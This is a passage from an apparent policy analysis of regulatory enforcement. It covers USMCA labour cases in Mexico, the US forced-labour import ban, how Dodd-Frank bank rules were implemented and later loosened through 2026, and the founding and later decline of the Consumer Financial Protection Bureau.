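One of the first cases involved a General Motors plant in Silao with about 6,500 workers. In April 2021 Mexican officials halted a vote on the plant's union contract after allegations that the incumbent union had destroyed ballots. The US government opened a case on its own initiative in May, and by early July the two governments had agreed on a plan for a new vote. In August the workers rejected the contract. They elected an independent union in February 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Labor Rights USMCA Cases*. The new union later won them an 8.5 per cent pay rise. The whole process took less time than the United States had needed to request consultations with Guatemala.

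Some cases take longer. Two dismissed workers at Corporación de Occidente, a tyre maker, petitioned in October 2025. Mexico found no violation in January 2026, and the governments did not agree on a remedy until that October, according to *Labor* (2026), a tracker by the trade compliance association ICPA. The company had to offer twelve workers either reinstatement with back pay or severance. Wallace (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, lists four cases that reached a remedy in February 2026, the oldest from a petition filed almost sixteen months earlier.

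### What the cases have achieved

By the end of 2024 the United States had used the mechanism 31 times. Opportimes (2025) reports gains for more than 43,000 workers, including over $6 million in back wages and benefits. That averages about $140 each, so many of these workers must have gained mainly in other ways, such as through a fair union election. Workers who had lost their jobs received more in one early case, where at least 154 of them shared more than $600,000, or roughly $3,900 each, according to a USTR (2024) fact sheet.

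The count had reached 51 by late October 2026, according to Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026). Brookings found that workers had gained a new union, a new or revised contract, or both in 11 of the 32 cases concluded by August 2025. In the car industry, eight major agreements covered 21,348 workers and raised pay by an average of 8.5 per cent while inflation was 5.5 per cent. At one parts factory, workers won the right to choose an independent union, but the company, already close to bankruptcy, shut the plant.

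These gains are real, but 43,000 workers are less than 1 per cent of Mexico's manufacturing workforce of more than five million. Some employers may behave better because they fear a case, and Brookings thinks this helped an independent union succeed at a 3M factory that never faced one. But it found no such effect large enough to show in wages across the economy. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins*, Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, an American union, said the mechanism "has not actually changed the reality". In *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026), a September statement published by the Trade Justice Network, unions credited the mechanism with dozens of victories but complained of flawed investigations and slow panels.

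### Mexican objections and the 2026 review

In the first case to reach a panel, about the San Martín mine, Mexico argued that the dispute had begun in 2007, long before the USMCA, and that there was no evidence the mine exported to the United States (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Mexico Will Address Labor Violations at Auto Facility*). The panel ruled in April 2024 that it had no jurisdiction. Two later panels, in August 2025 and March 2026, found that employers had denied workers their rights.

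The Mexican government remains committed to the mechanism but increasingly asks for more evidence, and it wants the United States to use it only as a last resort. A Mexican union leader told the newspaper El Universal that his government regards the mechanism as invasive. Mexico has some reason to feel singled out. Every case so far has concerned Mexico, and a case against an American plant is possible only if the plant is already under an enforced order from the National Labor Relations Board, the US labour regulator. But Mexico has cut the budgets of its own labour institutions, which makes outside pressure more necessary.

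In July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA for another 16 years. The agreement stays in force until 2036, with a review every year. Unions want the mechanism to cover farms and more kinds of rights, and to apply fully to American and Canadian workplaces. Industry associations want more transparency and more certainty about procedure, according to Opportimes (2026). The United States and Mexico added labour to the formal agenda for their talks in July, but ICPA cites reports that negotiators have postponed the hardest questions until 2027. By mid-October nobody had published a proposed change to the text.

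### Whether it depends on who is president

A union can't take an employer to a panel on its own, so use of the mechanism depends on the US government. President Trump's second administration takes a different view of unions from President Biden's, but it has kept using the mechanism. The pace has fallen slightly, from about 26 cases in Biden's last two years to the 20 that Vanguardia counts between January 2025 and late October 2026. Vanguardia describes this as an increase because there were only five cases in 2021 and 2022, but Biden's last two years are a fairer comparison. After a quiet 2025, there were 14 cases in the first ten months of 2026.

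The two administrations seem to have different reasons. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The USMCA* now presents the mechanism mainly as protection for American jobs. Opportimes reported that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, hinted that it had become a tool of industrial and trade policy. The current administration has meanwhile cut funding to groups that help Mexican workers organise, such as the Solidarity Center.

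The record of the two administrations suggests that enforcement can survive a change of party if each party has its own use for it, though two are too few to be sure. Enforcement could still weaken if an administration wanted something else from Mexico, such as help with migration, and offered to stop enforcing the rules at Mexican factories in return.

### The ban on goods made with forced labour

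Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports of goods made by prisoners or other forced workers. Anyone can report a suspect product, but the customs agency decides whether to block it.

Congress originally included a large exception in the ban on importing goods made with forced labour. It covered goods that American producers couldn't supply enough of to meet demand. The United States grows almost no cocoa, for example, so a company could legally import beans that forced workers had picked. The exception protected American manufacturers and shoppers from shortages, but it also exempted many of the industries where the ban might have mattered most. Customs issued fewer than 40 orders in the law's first 85 years, and none from 2001 to 2015.

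Congress repealed the exception in February 2016, after journalists had traced seafood caught or processed by enslaved workers to American shops. Customs issued four orders that year but none in 2017, so the exception can't have been the only obstacle. Investigators still had to find evidence inside foreign factories, whose owners had good reason to hide it. Customs issued about a dozen orders in 2020, as Congress and the public paid more attention to forced labour in Xinjiang, a region of western China.

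The Guatemala panel put the burden of proof on the government bringing the complaint, although the employers held most of the evidence. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which Congress passed in 2021, puts the burden on importers instead. Customs officials presume that any goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise, and they have since stopped thousands of shipments.

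ICPA reports that the United States also imposed tariffs on 60 economies over forced labour in July 2026. A tariff on a whole country gives an individual employer much less reason to change, because the same rate applies to its goods whether or not it uses forced workers.

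## Bank regulation in the United States after the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act is the main law Congress passed in response to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. It fits the last row of Wilson's table fairly well, because millions of people lost their jobs or savings in the crisis and the act's strictest requirements applied to a few dozen large banks. But Congress left hundreds of decisions to regulators, so banks that had lost in Congress could try again to influence the rules while the agencies wrote them.

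Some parts of the Dodd-Frank Act were carried out much more fully than others. Large banks now have about twice as much capital, relative to the risks they take, as in early 2009. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators took almost three and a half years to write a ban on speculative trading by banks, and later loosened it. They never finished a rule on bankers' bonuses that was due in 2011.

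### How the act passed

The financial crisis was severe enough to make almost any reform seem possible. Unemployment rose from 4.5 per cent in April 2007 to 10.1 per cent in October 2009, and the government committed funds equal to 30 per cent of national output to supporting the financial sector (Woolley and Ziegler, 2011). Their paper, *The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States*, examines why the crisis produced a law that was tougher than the banks wanted but left most of the old system in place.

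Their explanation is that the White House and Congress were dealing with two groups at once. President Obama needed the big banks' help to manage the crisis, so his administration stayed on good terms with their executives and proposed to keep most of the existing regulators. He also needed the support of voters who were furious about the bailouts, so his administration gave a platform to two outsiders with their own plans. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or "the Fed"), wanted to stop banks from trading for their own profit. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, wanted a new bureau to protect consumers. A coalition of advocacy groups, most of them new to financial regulation, supported both proposals.

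The plan Obama published in June 2009 didn't include Volcker's ban. He adopted it in January 2010, two days after the Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts to the Republican Scott Brown. The Democrats then needed Brown's vote to pass the act, and he wanted to let banks keep some of their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. The final text let a bank put up to 3 per cent of its core capital into such funds. The Senate passed the act in July by 60 votes to 39.

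Woolley and Ziegler argue that the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't fit the usual theory that concentrated interests get the rules they prefer. They are right about the vote, but they also warn that hostile interests might later weaken the rules and the agencies.

### Telling a bet from a service

Section 619 of the act, known as the Volcker Rule, bans banks from *proprietary trading*, which means buying and selling securities with their own money to profit from price changes. Its supporters thought a bank with government-insured deposits shouldn't gamble, because taxpayers might have to cover its losses. The statute lets banks hedge their risks and act as market-makers, which buy securities from customers and hold them until other customers want them.

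Speculation and trading to serve customers can look identical to an outsider. Suppose a bank buys $50 million of bonds from a pension fund on Monday and sells them at a profit on Friday. The bank was making a market if it bought the bonds because it expected customers to want them, and speculating if it bought them because it expected the price to rise. Many traders would have had both reasons. Congress left regulators to decide what evidence a bank would need to show that it was making a market, and therefore how much of its trading could continue.

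### Who took part in writing the Volcker Rule

Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, studied who contacted regulators between July 2010, when the act became law, and October 2011, when the regulators published a draft of the rule. (The title quotes a citizen's letter, including its spelling.) Outsiders can usually see little of this stage, but the agencies chose to publish logs of their meetings about Dodd-Frank.

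A new council of regulators asked for comments in the autumn of 2010 and received about 8,000 letters, an unusually large number for a technical subject. Of these, 7,316, or 91 per cent, were versions of one form letter that three advocacy groups had given their members. Individuals wrote another 515 themselves. Those letters averaged 86 words, about half were shorter than 50, and one contained only the word "regulate". The longest letter, from a trade association for securities firms, was 19,500 words.

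Many of the citizens' letters called bankers criminals and asked why nobody had gone to jail. They showed regulators that the public was angry, but hardly any gave advice on how to distinguish market-making from a bet. The industry's letters cited statutes, court cases and data, though Krawiec found that firms of the same type made much the same arguments.

The meeting logs were even more one-sided. Krawiec counted each organisation separately, so a single group meeting could add several to the total.

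| Who met regulators about the Volcker Rule | Number of times |
|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 |
| Financial trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 |
| Public-interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 |
| Paul Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors, and their staffs | 12 |

The industry accounted for 93 per cent of the total. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 meetings, nearly as many as everyone outside the industry combined. Industry contacts outnumbered those by advocacy groups by about 22 to one, compared with the 120 to one that Wagner and colleagues found before EPA's draft rules on toxic pollution. The two studies counted different things, but one would expect a smaller imbalance while the public is still angry.

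Krawiec had thought that some financial firms might support the ban. Hedge funds, for example, compete with banks' trading desks and could have gained if the desks closed. Instead, they asked regulators to interpret the rule narrowly because they wanted banks to keep investing in their funds. Large investors such as pension funds, which the rule was partly meant to protect from conflicts of interest, hardly took part. Regulators therefore heard little disagreement from within the industry.

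Krawiec measured attempts to influence the rule and was careful not to claim that they worked. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, lists her study among those that find rule-writing biased in favour of regulated firms. Her evidence does not establish this bias, because a regulator can attend 351 meetings and still refuse what the banks ask for.

The public's side also became better at technical argument. Regulators received more than 17,000 comments on the draft. Claypool and Naylor's *In record numbers, public citizens call for strong Volcker Rule* credits over 15,700 of them to their own group, Public Citizen. Most of the comments were again versions of a form letter, but U.S. PIRG's *We Tell the Financial Regulators* describes a 72-page letter from a coalition of advocates and unions. According to Truthout's *An Interview With Occupy the SEC About Their Volcker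 Rule Comment Letter*, a group of Occupy Wall Street activists sent a 325-page letter that answered the regulators' questions point by point. Regulators cited the activists' letter more than 200 times when they explained the final rule. A few volunteers with experience in finance probably did more to shape the details than thousands of people who signed a form letter.

### The final rule and its revisions

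The draft Volcker rule ran to 298 pages, and Public Citizen complained in *Regulators Ignore Intent of Volcker Rule's Promise to Reshape Wall Street* that it drew too few clear lines between what banks could and couldn't do. While regulators were revising it, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades by a London office that was supposedly hedging the bank's risks. The scandal brought back some of the attention that the banks' critics had lost, and the final rule, which five agencies adopted in December 2013, was stricter about hedging than the draft. A bank had to tie each hedge to specific risks, and its chief executive had to attest every year that the bank had a compliance programme.

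Banks had until July 2015 to comply with the Volcker Rule, and regulators gave them up to seven more years to sell some investments in funds. Several of the largest banks had already closed or sold the desks that traded only for the bank's own profit. These closures are the clearest sign that the rule worked, though they are weak evidence about speculation on desks that also serve customers. In 2017 the Fed fined Deutsche Bank $19.7 million for weak compliance with the rule, and there have been few penalties since. So few penalties could mean banks obey the rule or examiners rarely find violations. Regulators don't publish the trading data that banks send them, so outsiders can't tell which.

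In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule. This was easy to defend because these banks did little of the trading that had worried Volcker. In 2019 regulators also changed the rule for large banks. They dropped the presumption that a position held for less than 60 days was proprietary unless the bank could show otherwise. They had a good reason to do so, because market-makers often sell within days and the presumption had covered a lot of ordinary business. But they also let banks show that they were making markets by staying within risk limits that the banks set themselves, subject to supervision. In 2020 regulators let banks invest more freely in venture capital and some credit funds.

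The ban remains in force, but banks have more say over which trades count as market-making and which as speculation. Nobody has shown publicly how much speculative trading has returned as a result.

### The bonus rule that six agencies never finished

Before the crisis, a trader could collect a bonus on one year's profit from loans that would fail three years later. Section 956 of the act required regulators to ban incentive pay that encourages "inappropriate risks" at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. Six agencies had to write the rule jointly by April 2011: the Fed, the FDIC (which insures deposits), the OCC (which supervises national banks), the SEC (which regulates securities markets), and the regulators of credit unions and housing finance.

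In 2011 the agencies proposed a rule that would have made executives at the largest institutions wait at least three years for half of their incentive pay, but they never completed it. In 2016 they proposed a stricter version. A senior executive at a bank with more than $250 billion in assets would have had to wait four years for 60 per cent of an annual bonus, and could have lost that money if the bank's bets went badly. This version was still unfinished when President Trump took office the next year. In 2024 four of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again, but the Fed and the SEC didn't join them. The Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, said he first wanted to understand what problem the rule would solve. The FDIC withdrew its support in March 2025 under new leadership, and there is still no joint rule.

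When agencies share a duty, any one of them can delay the others. By Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic, if each of six agencies independently had a 70 per cent chance of being willing to sign in a given year, all six would be willing in only about 12 per cent of years. Their leaders also change at different times, so one agency may get a chairman who opposes the rule just as another is ready to adopt it. The agencies share the blame for any delay. Section 956 also had nothing like the Clean Air Act's "hammer", which gave firms a reason to want an overdue rule finished.

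Other Dodd-Frank rules suggest that shared responsibility only partly explains the delay. Five agencies finished the Volcker Rule, although they had a Treasury secretary who was legally required to coordinate them and a president who wanted it done. The SEC alone was responsible for a rule that makes companies recover executives' bonuses after an accounting error, and it did not finish the rule until 2022. Rules on pay seem to take a long time whoever writes them, probably because the executives who would lose money also decide what their companies lobby for.

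The lack of a rule on incentive pay may have done less harm than its history suggests. After bank regulators issued guidance on incentive pay in 2010, many large banks began to defer more of their executives' bonuses. But banks can change these policies at any time, and examiners have less power to enforce guidance than a rule.

### Higher capital and central clearing

Regulators carried out other parts of the reform fairly thoroughly. The Fed's annual stress tests estimate how large banks would fare in a deep recession. At the banks tested, the most reliable form of capital rose from about 5.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to over 12 per cent by 2017. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets could absorb about $120 billion of losses, up from $55 billion. Dodd-Frank required the tests and set a floor for capital, but much of the increase came from Basel III, an international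 agreement that regulators negotiated separately.

Capital requirements had some advantages that the bonus rule lacked. Banks publish their capital ratios every quarter, so investors and journalists can easily check them. The Fed could also restrict the dividends of a bank that fell short. Congress can't cut the Fed's budget because the Fed pays its own expenses, but the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates derivatives, depend on Congress for money and had to fight for it while writing their Dodd-Frank rules.

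The act also changed how banks trade *swaps*, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the risk that a borrower will default. Before the crisis, two firms usually agreed a swap privately, and few outsiders knew who would lose money if one of them failed. The insurer AIG lost so much on swaps that in 2008 the Fed lent it $85 billion to prevent a default. Dodd-Frank required most standard swaps to go through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both. According to the CFTC, firms cleared about 15 per cent of swaps by value in 2007 and about 75 per cent by 2015.

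Clearing has lasted partly because some companies make money from it, as Patashnik's theory would predict. CME Group and IntercontinentalExchange opposed Dodd-Frank, as You recounts, but both own clearing houses that earn fees from trades the act requires to be cleared. But clearing also concentrates risk in a few clearing houses that governments could hardly allow to fail.

Banks won a change to Dodd-Frank's Section 716, which would have made them move some of their riskier swaps out of the businesses that hold insured deposits. In 2013 the New York Times reported that Citigroup's suggestions appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to undo most of the section. Similar language would have been much harder to pass in a separate vote to help Citigroup, but it became law in December 2014 as part of a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open.

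### Coffee's cycle and Romano's reply

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the legal scholar John Coffee expected much of this weakening. He starts from Olson's argument that investors are too dispersed to organise. After a crash, political entrepreneurs can organise them for a while, and Congress passes a reform. Regulators then implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually Congress erodes it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

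He thinks the problem is worst for rules against *systemic risk*, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. Pension funds and unions often speak for investors, but they may side with the banks on these rules because tighter ones could reduce lending and employment. That leaves nobody whose main interest is preventing the next crisis.

*Turning a Blind Eye* (Wilmarth, 2013) found that 279 deadlines for Dodd-Frank rules had passed by June 2013 and that regulators had missed 175 of them (63 per cent). Wilmarth blames lobbying, lawsuits by trade associations, and bills in Congress to repeal parts of the act or freeze the agencies' budgets. His figures support the first part of Coffee's cycle, but many of the rules were only late. By a law firm's count, agencies had finished about 70 per cent of the required rules by mid-2016. A missed deadline is therefore poor evidence that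 a rule will never appear, as was also true of EPA's toxics rules.

Roberta Romano, a legal scholar at Yale, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of financial reform. She argues that legislators in a crisis act before anyone properly understands what went wrong, and fill the bill with proposals that advocates had ready. A bad law is then hard to repeal, because a repeal has to get past so many committees and votes. Her main example was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed almost unanimously after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Most of the studies she reviewed gave little reason to think that some of its central provisions, such as a ban on auditors selling consulting services to their clients, would improve companies' accounts. She recommends that crisis laws expire after several years unless Congress renews them.

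Coffee accepts that reform laws often contain flaws, but says the later part of the cycle usually removes them quickly. The history of Sarbanes-Oxley partly supports him. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted small public companies from one of the law's most expensive audits, and in 2012 it gave many newly listed companies up to five years' relief. Coffee's theory also implies that an expiry date would help the industry, because banks now need a majority to repeal a rule, but would then only have to block its renewal, at a time when few voters were watching.

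Romano can fairly answer that an industry has no reason to repair flaws that hurt everyone else, and that it will seek relief from the provisions that cost it most, whether or not they are the worst ones. The Volcker Rule supports her on another point. Volcker himself said in 2010 that proprietary trading had not been central to the crisis, but Congress still passed the ban, and large banks must still spend money complying with it.

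The two theories are largely compatible. Romano is mostly right that the text of a crisis law is hard to remove, as Freitas-Groff found for laws in general, and Coffee is mostly right that regulators can apply the text less strictly, sometimes with help from Congress. Romano and Coffee disagree about whether this loosening is a loss. The answer depends on whether a particular rule was protecting anyone, which can't be determined in advance from either theory. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is the best-known test case.

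### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank applied stricter standards to every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31, with support from 17 members of the Democratic caucus. The largest Wall Street banks gained little from the higher threshold. The bill's most effective supporters were smaller banks, which, like the truckers who frustrated Peltzman's committee in 1971, exist in almost every congressional district.

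The old threshold was also hard to defend. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, thought it was too low. But he had an interest in raising it as a director of Signature Bank, which benefited from the change. Signature failed in March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $57 billion in assets in 2018 to $211 billion in 2021. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, and many belonged to technology start-ups with the same investors, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10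 March.

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the Fed's own review and published it that April. The reviewers put much of the blame on the bank's managers. They also blamed the Fed's supervisors for finding problems too late and then acting too slowly (Texas Bankers Association, *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted*, 2026). The bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The most disputed finding was that the Fed had made these problems worse by relaxing its rules after the 2018 law and shifting towards less assertive supervision. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

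Critics replied that the old rules might not have saved the bank. The Fed's stress tests at the time mostly modeled a recession with falling interest rates, so they probably would not have revealed the danger from rising ones. The bank also owned large amounts of government-backed bonds, which count as safe under liquidity rules. Barr's review estimated that the bank would still have fallen short of the full liquidity requirement in the months before it failed. But no one can know whether meeting that requirement would have stopped customers from withdrawing $40 billion in a day.

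In September 2026 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, announced the first findings of an outside review by Starling, a consulting firm (Bowman, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. It blamed their delay on unclear authority and a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. It found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, Trump's first vice chair for supervision, had caused the delay. Quarles had left that position in October 2021 (NBC Palm Springs, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, 2026).

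Neither review is fully independent. Barr wanted stricter rules and his report gave him a reason to propose them, while Bowman wants lighter rules. Warren, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had called for an investigation into the choice of Starling because of its connections to Quarles, and she said Starling's findings appeared to "rewrite history". The Fed hadn't released the full report when Bowman announced the findings. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so that version may contain little new evidence.

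The reviews agree more than the debate about them suggests, since both found that supervisors saw trouble but waited for more proof. Barr's review attributed some of that hesitation to a change in policy after 2018, while Starling's attributed it to older habits. Quarles's departure doesn't rule out the policy change as a cause, because staff can keep following a policy after the official who encouraged it has left. There is reasonable evidence that weaker rules contributed to the bank's failure, but it falls well short of showing that the bank would have survived under the original act.

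### Capital rules in 2026

Barr used the bank failures of 2023 to argue for higher capital requirements. That July, regulators proposed completing the Basel III agreement with rules that would have raised requirements by about 16 per cent on average, and by about 20 per cent for the largest banks. Banks campaigned publicly against the plan and persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Fed to reconsider. According to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026), some of the Fed's own governors also opposed the plan, which went well beyond the international agreement. In 2024 Barr outlined a version that would have raised requirements by about 9 per cent, but the agencies hadn't adopted it when Trump returned to office.

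Bowman then moved to lower capital requirements instead. In February she told the Senate Banking Committee that the Fed was considering changes to all four parts of its capital framework for large banks (Bowman, 2026). Regulators' March proposals would cut required capital by 4.8 per cent at the largest banks, 5.2 per cent at regional banks and 7.8 per cent at community banks, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). A large bank that must have $100 billion of capital today would need about $95 billion under this plan, and would have needed about $120 billion under the 2023 plan. Most of the industry's gain therefore came from stopping the 2023 increase. The proposed cut would reverse only a small part of the rise in capital since 2009.

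Besides the March proposals, a separate rule from November 2025 eased the *leverage ratio*, which limits a bank's borrowing regardless of how risky its assets are. According to Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026), the rule lowers required capital by less than 2 per cent for the parent companies of the biggest banks, but by more for their deposit-taking subsidiaries. The subsidiaries' minimum ratio falls from 6 per cent to at most 4 per cent. Regulators said the old rule discouraged banks from trading US government bonds, which carry little risk of default. That is a respectable reason, but a narrower rule could have exempted these bonds and left the requirement for other assets unchanged.

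On 30 September 2026 the Fed's governors voted 6 to 1 to change the stress tests. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will average each bank's results over two years and seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year. Averaging will make requirements steadier. Publishing the models could expose mistakes in them, but it could also help banks design their portfolios to pass, as European car makers designed engines for a laboratory test they knew in advance.

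One proposal would make the rules stricter. Banks with more than about $100 billion in assets would have to count unrealised losses on some of their bonds against their capital, after a five-year transition, according to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief* (2026). The proposal responds to the bank failures of 2023, but it would have counted only part of Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses. It mainly covers bonds that a bank is prepared to sell, and Silicon Valley Bank had classified most of its bonds as ones it would keep until they matured.

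Supervision is changing too. Bowman, in *Supervision and regulation*, says that many of the Fed's outstanding warnings to banks concerned procedures or paperwork, and that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks. On 4 December regulators finished revising their bank rating system with the same aim (Hill 2026, *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*). Fewer minor warnings might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where the serious warnings were among 31. But the FDIC and the OCC have also cut their staff significantly (National Mortgage News, *Bank prudential regulators Senate testimony*), so examiners who already hesitated to act without certainty will have fewer colleagues to help them confirm problems.

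At the beginning of December, the Fed had not yet adopted the March proposals, but Bowman told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Banks were still asking for further changes, including one to the treatment of unused credit-card limits. Banks currently need no capital for these limits because they can cancel them at any time, but the proposal would count 10 per cent of the unused amount as borrowed. Regulators doubt that banks would cancel their customers' cards in a crisis. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that bank executives no longer expected major changes.

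The advocacy group Better Markets has sued the Fed, accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of Wall Street banks to influence the proposals. The Fed has responded that nobody can challenge rules before they are final, according to *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026). If true, the accusation would be better evidence of capture than most of what critics have offered about Dodd-Frank, because it concerns a deliberate effort by named firms. But even without secret meetings, a change of president explains much of the shift, because Trump chose Bowman to lead supervision when her preference for lighter rules was already well known.

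The banks also worry that their gains won't last. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, several executives told reporters in October that they hoped Bowman would win the votes of governors appointed by Democratic presidents, because that would make the rules harder for a later administration to reverse. A few executives wanted her to prioritize deeper cuts, but most preferred a quick vote on a package that both parties' appointees could support. Barr, who is still a governor, voted against the proposals in March. The other two Democratic appointees, Lisa Cook and Philip Jefferson, voted for them but said they would judge the final version separately.

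## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: an agency built to speak for dispersed consumers

Dodd-Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates the companies that sell mortgages, credit cards and other financial products to households. If a bank overcharges ten million customers by $30 each, it gains $300 million, but no customer has lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. The bureau's lawyers and investigators were supposed to act for those customers so that they didn't have to organise.

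The bureau brought several hundred cases in its first fourteen years. Since February 2025, its leaders have tried to dismantle it. Courts have kept it open, but it started only one new enforcement case between April 2025 and October 2026.

### What each feature was meant to cure

In *Dodd-Frank*, Kus (2016) describes consumer groups' objections to the old system. Several regulators shared the job of protecting consumers, and none had made it a priority. The regulators' main concern was keeping banks solvent, and an abusive fee that earns a lot makes a bank look safer. Some lenders could also choose a more lenient regulator. An agency devoted only to protecting consumers wouldn't have to weigh borrowers' interests against banks' profits, and lenders would find it harder to avoid.

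Congress put one director in charge of the bureau for a five-year term, and the president could dismiss the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Having a single director was meant to prevent the deadlocks that slow commissions down, and the limits on dismissal were meant to protect the director from White House pressure. The bureau's money came from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap of 12 per cent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Unlike the SEC and the CFTC, the bureau therefore didn't have to ask Congress for a budget every year.

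The bureau also opened a public complaint database in 2012. It forwards each complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond. A customer with one strange charge can't tell whether it was a mistake or a policy, but examiners can use a thousand similar complaints to decide where to look. The database made fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected people to report problems, much easier for consumers.

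Banks of all sizes opposed the agency at first. The sponsors then agreed that the agency would supervise only banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and the small banks dropped their opposition. Kus thinks this split was crucial, because after the crash small banks had more influence in Congress than large ones.

### What it did before 2025

The Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026) repeats the bureau's best-known figure, more than $21 billion returned to consumers. The total comes from the bureau itself and includes cancelled debts as well as cash. About $2 billion of it comes from a single 2022 order against Wells Fargo. Averaged over fourteen years, $21 billion is less than $6 a year for each American adult, an amount few people would notice losing.

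That figure leaves out any abuse the bureau deterred and savings from its rules. In 2024 the bureau adopted caps on credit-card late fees and overdraft charges, which it estimated would together save consumers about $15 billion a year. Neither cap took effect, and if they had, banks might have recovered some of the money through other charges.

Less evidence comes from outside the bureau. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counts between 8 and 56 new enforcement cases a year before 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared banks above and below the $10 billion threshold and found that the bureau's oversight hadn't significantly reduced mortgage lending overall, although lending to some riskier borrowers seemed to fall. This is evidence against the banks' prediction that the bureau would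 severely restrict credit, but the study doesn't measure what consumers gained.

The bureau received about 3 million consumer complaints in 2024. Oregonians filed 8,800 of them and got more than $700,000 from companies in response, or roughly $80 per complaint. The dollar figures don't include corrections to records, which many people who complain want.

### Losing control of the director

In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Congress couldn't limit the president's ability to dismiss a single director with so much executive power. The case came from Seila Law, a debt-relief firm that was resisting a bureau investigation. The court left the rest of the bureau intact, so one person still ran it, but the president could now replace that person at any time.

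Presidents of both parties used the new power. On his first day in office, President Biden had Trump's appointee resign as director, and in February 2025 Trump dismissed Biden's choice, Rohit Chopra. Under the original law, Chopra could have stayed until at least October 2026. A commission would have been slower to take over, though Trump has dismissed commissioners at other agencies too.

Trump chose Russell Vought, the White House budget director, as acting director. Vought ordered mass layoffs, tried to cut off the bureau's funding and ended the lease on its headquarters, according to Salon's *The Trump administration's plan for protecting consumers* (2026), a ProPublica investigation. His legal time limit in the role ran out on 1 August 2026, and his deputy, Mark Paoletta, replaced him (Mondaq's *Deputy Director Paoletta Assumes CFPB Acting Director Role*). Trump has nominated Brian Johnson,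 a Capital One executive who worked at the bureau during Trump's first term, as permanent director.

### A director who doesn't ask for money

The bureau's funding survived its main legal challenge in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 against a trade association of payday lenders. The association had argued that the Constitution required Congress to approve the money regularly. Mortgage bankers, home builders and estate agents had warned the court that striking down the bureau's rules could disrupt the housing market. These groups had built their business around the rules and so had a reason to defend them, much as Patashnik would expect.

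Congress could still change the arrangement by ordinary legislation. In July 2025 Republicans cut the cap on what the bureau could request by almost half, from 12 to 6.5 per cent, as part of a large budget law. The Senate passed the law on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote.

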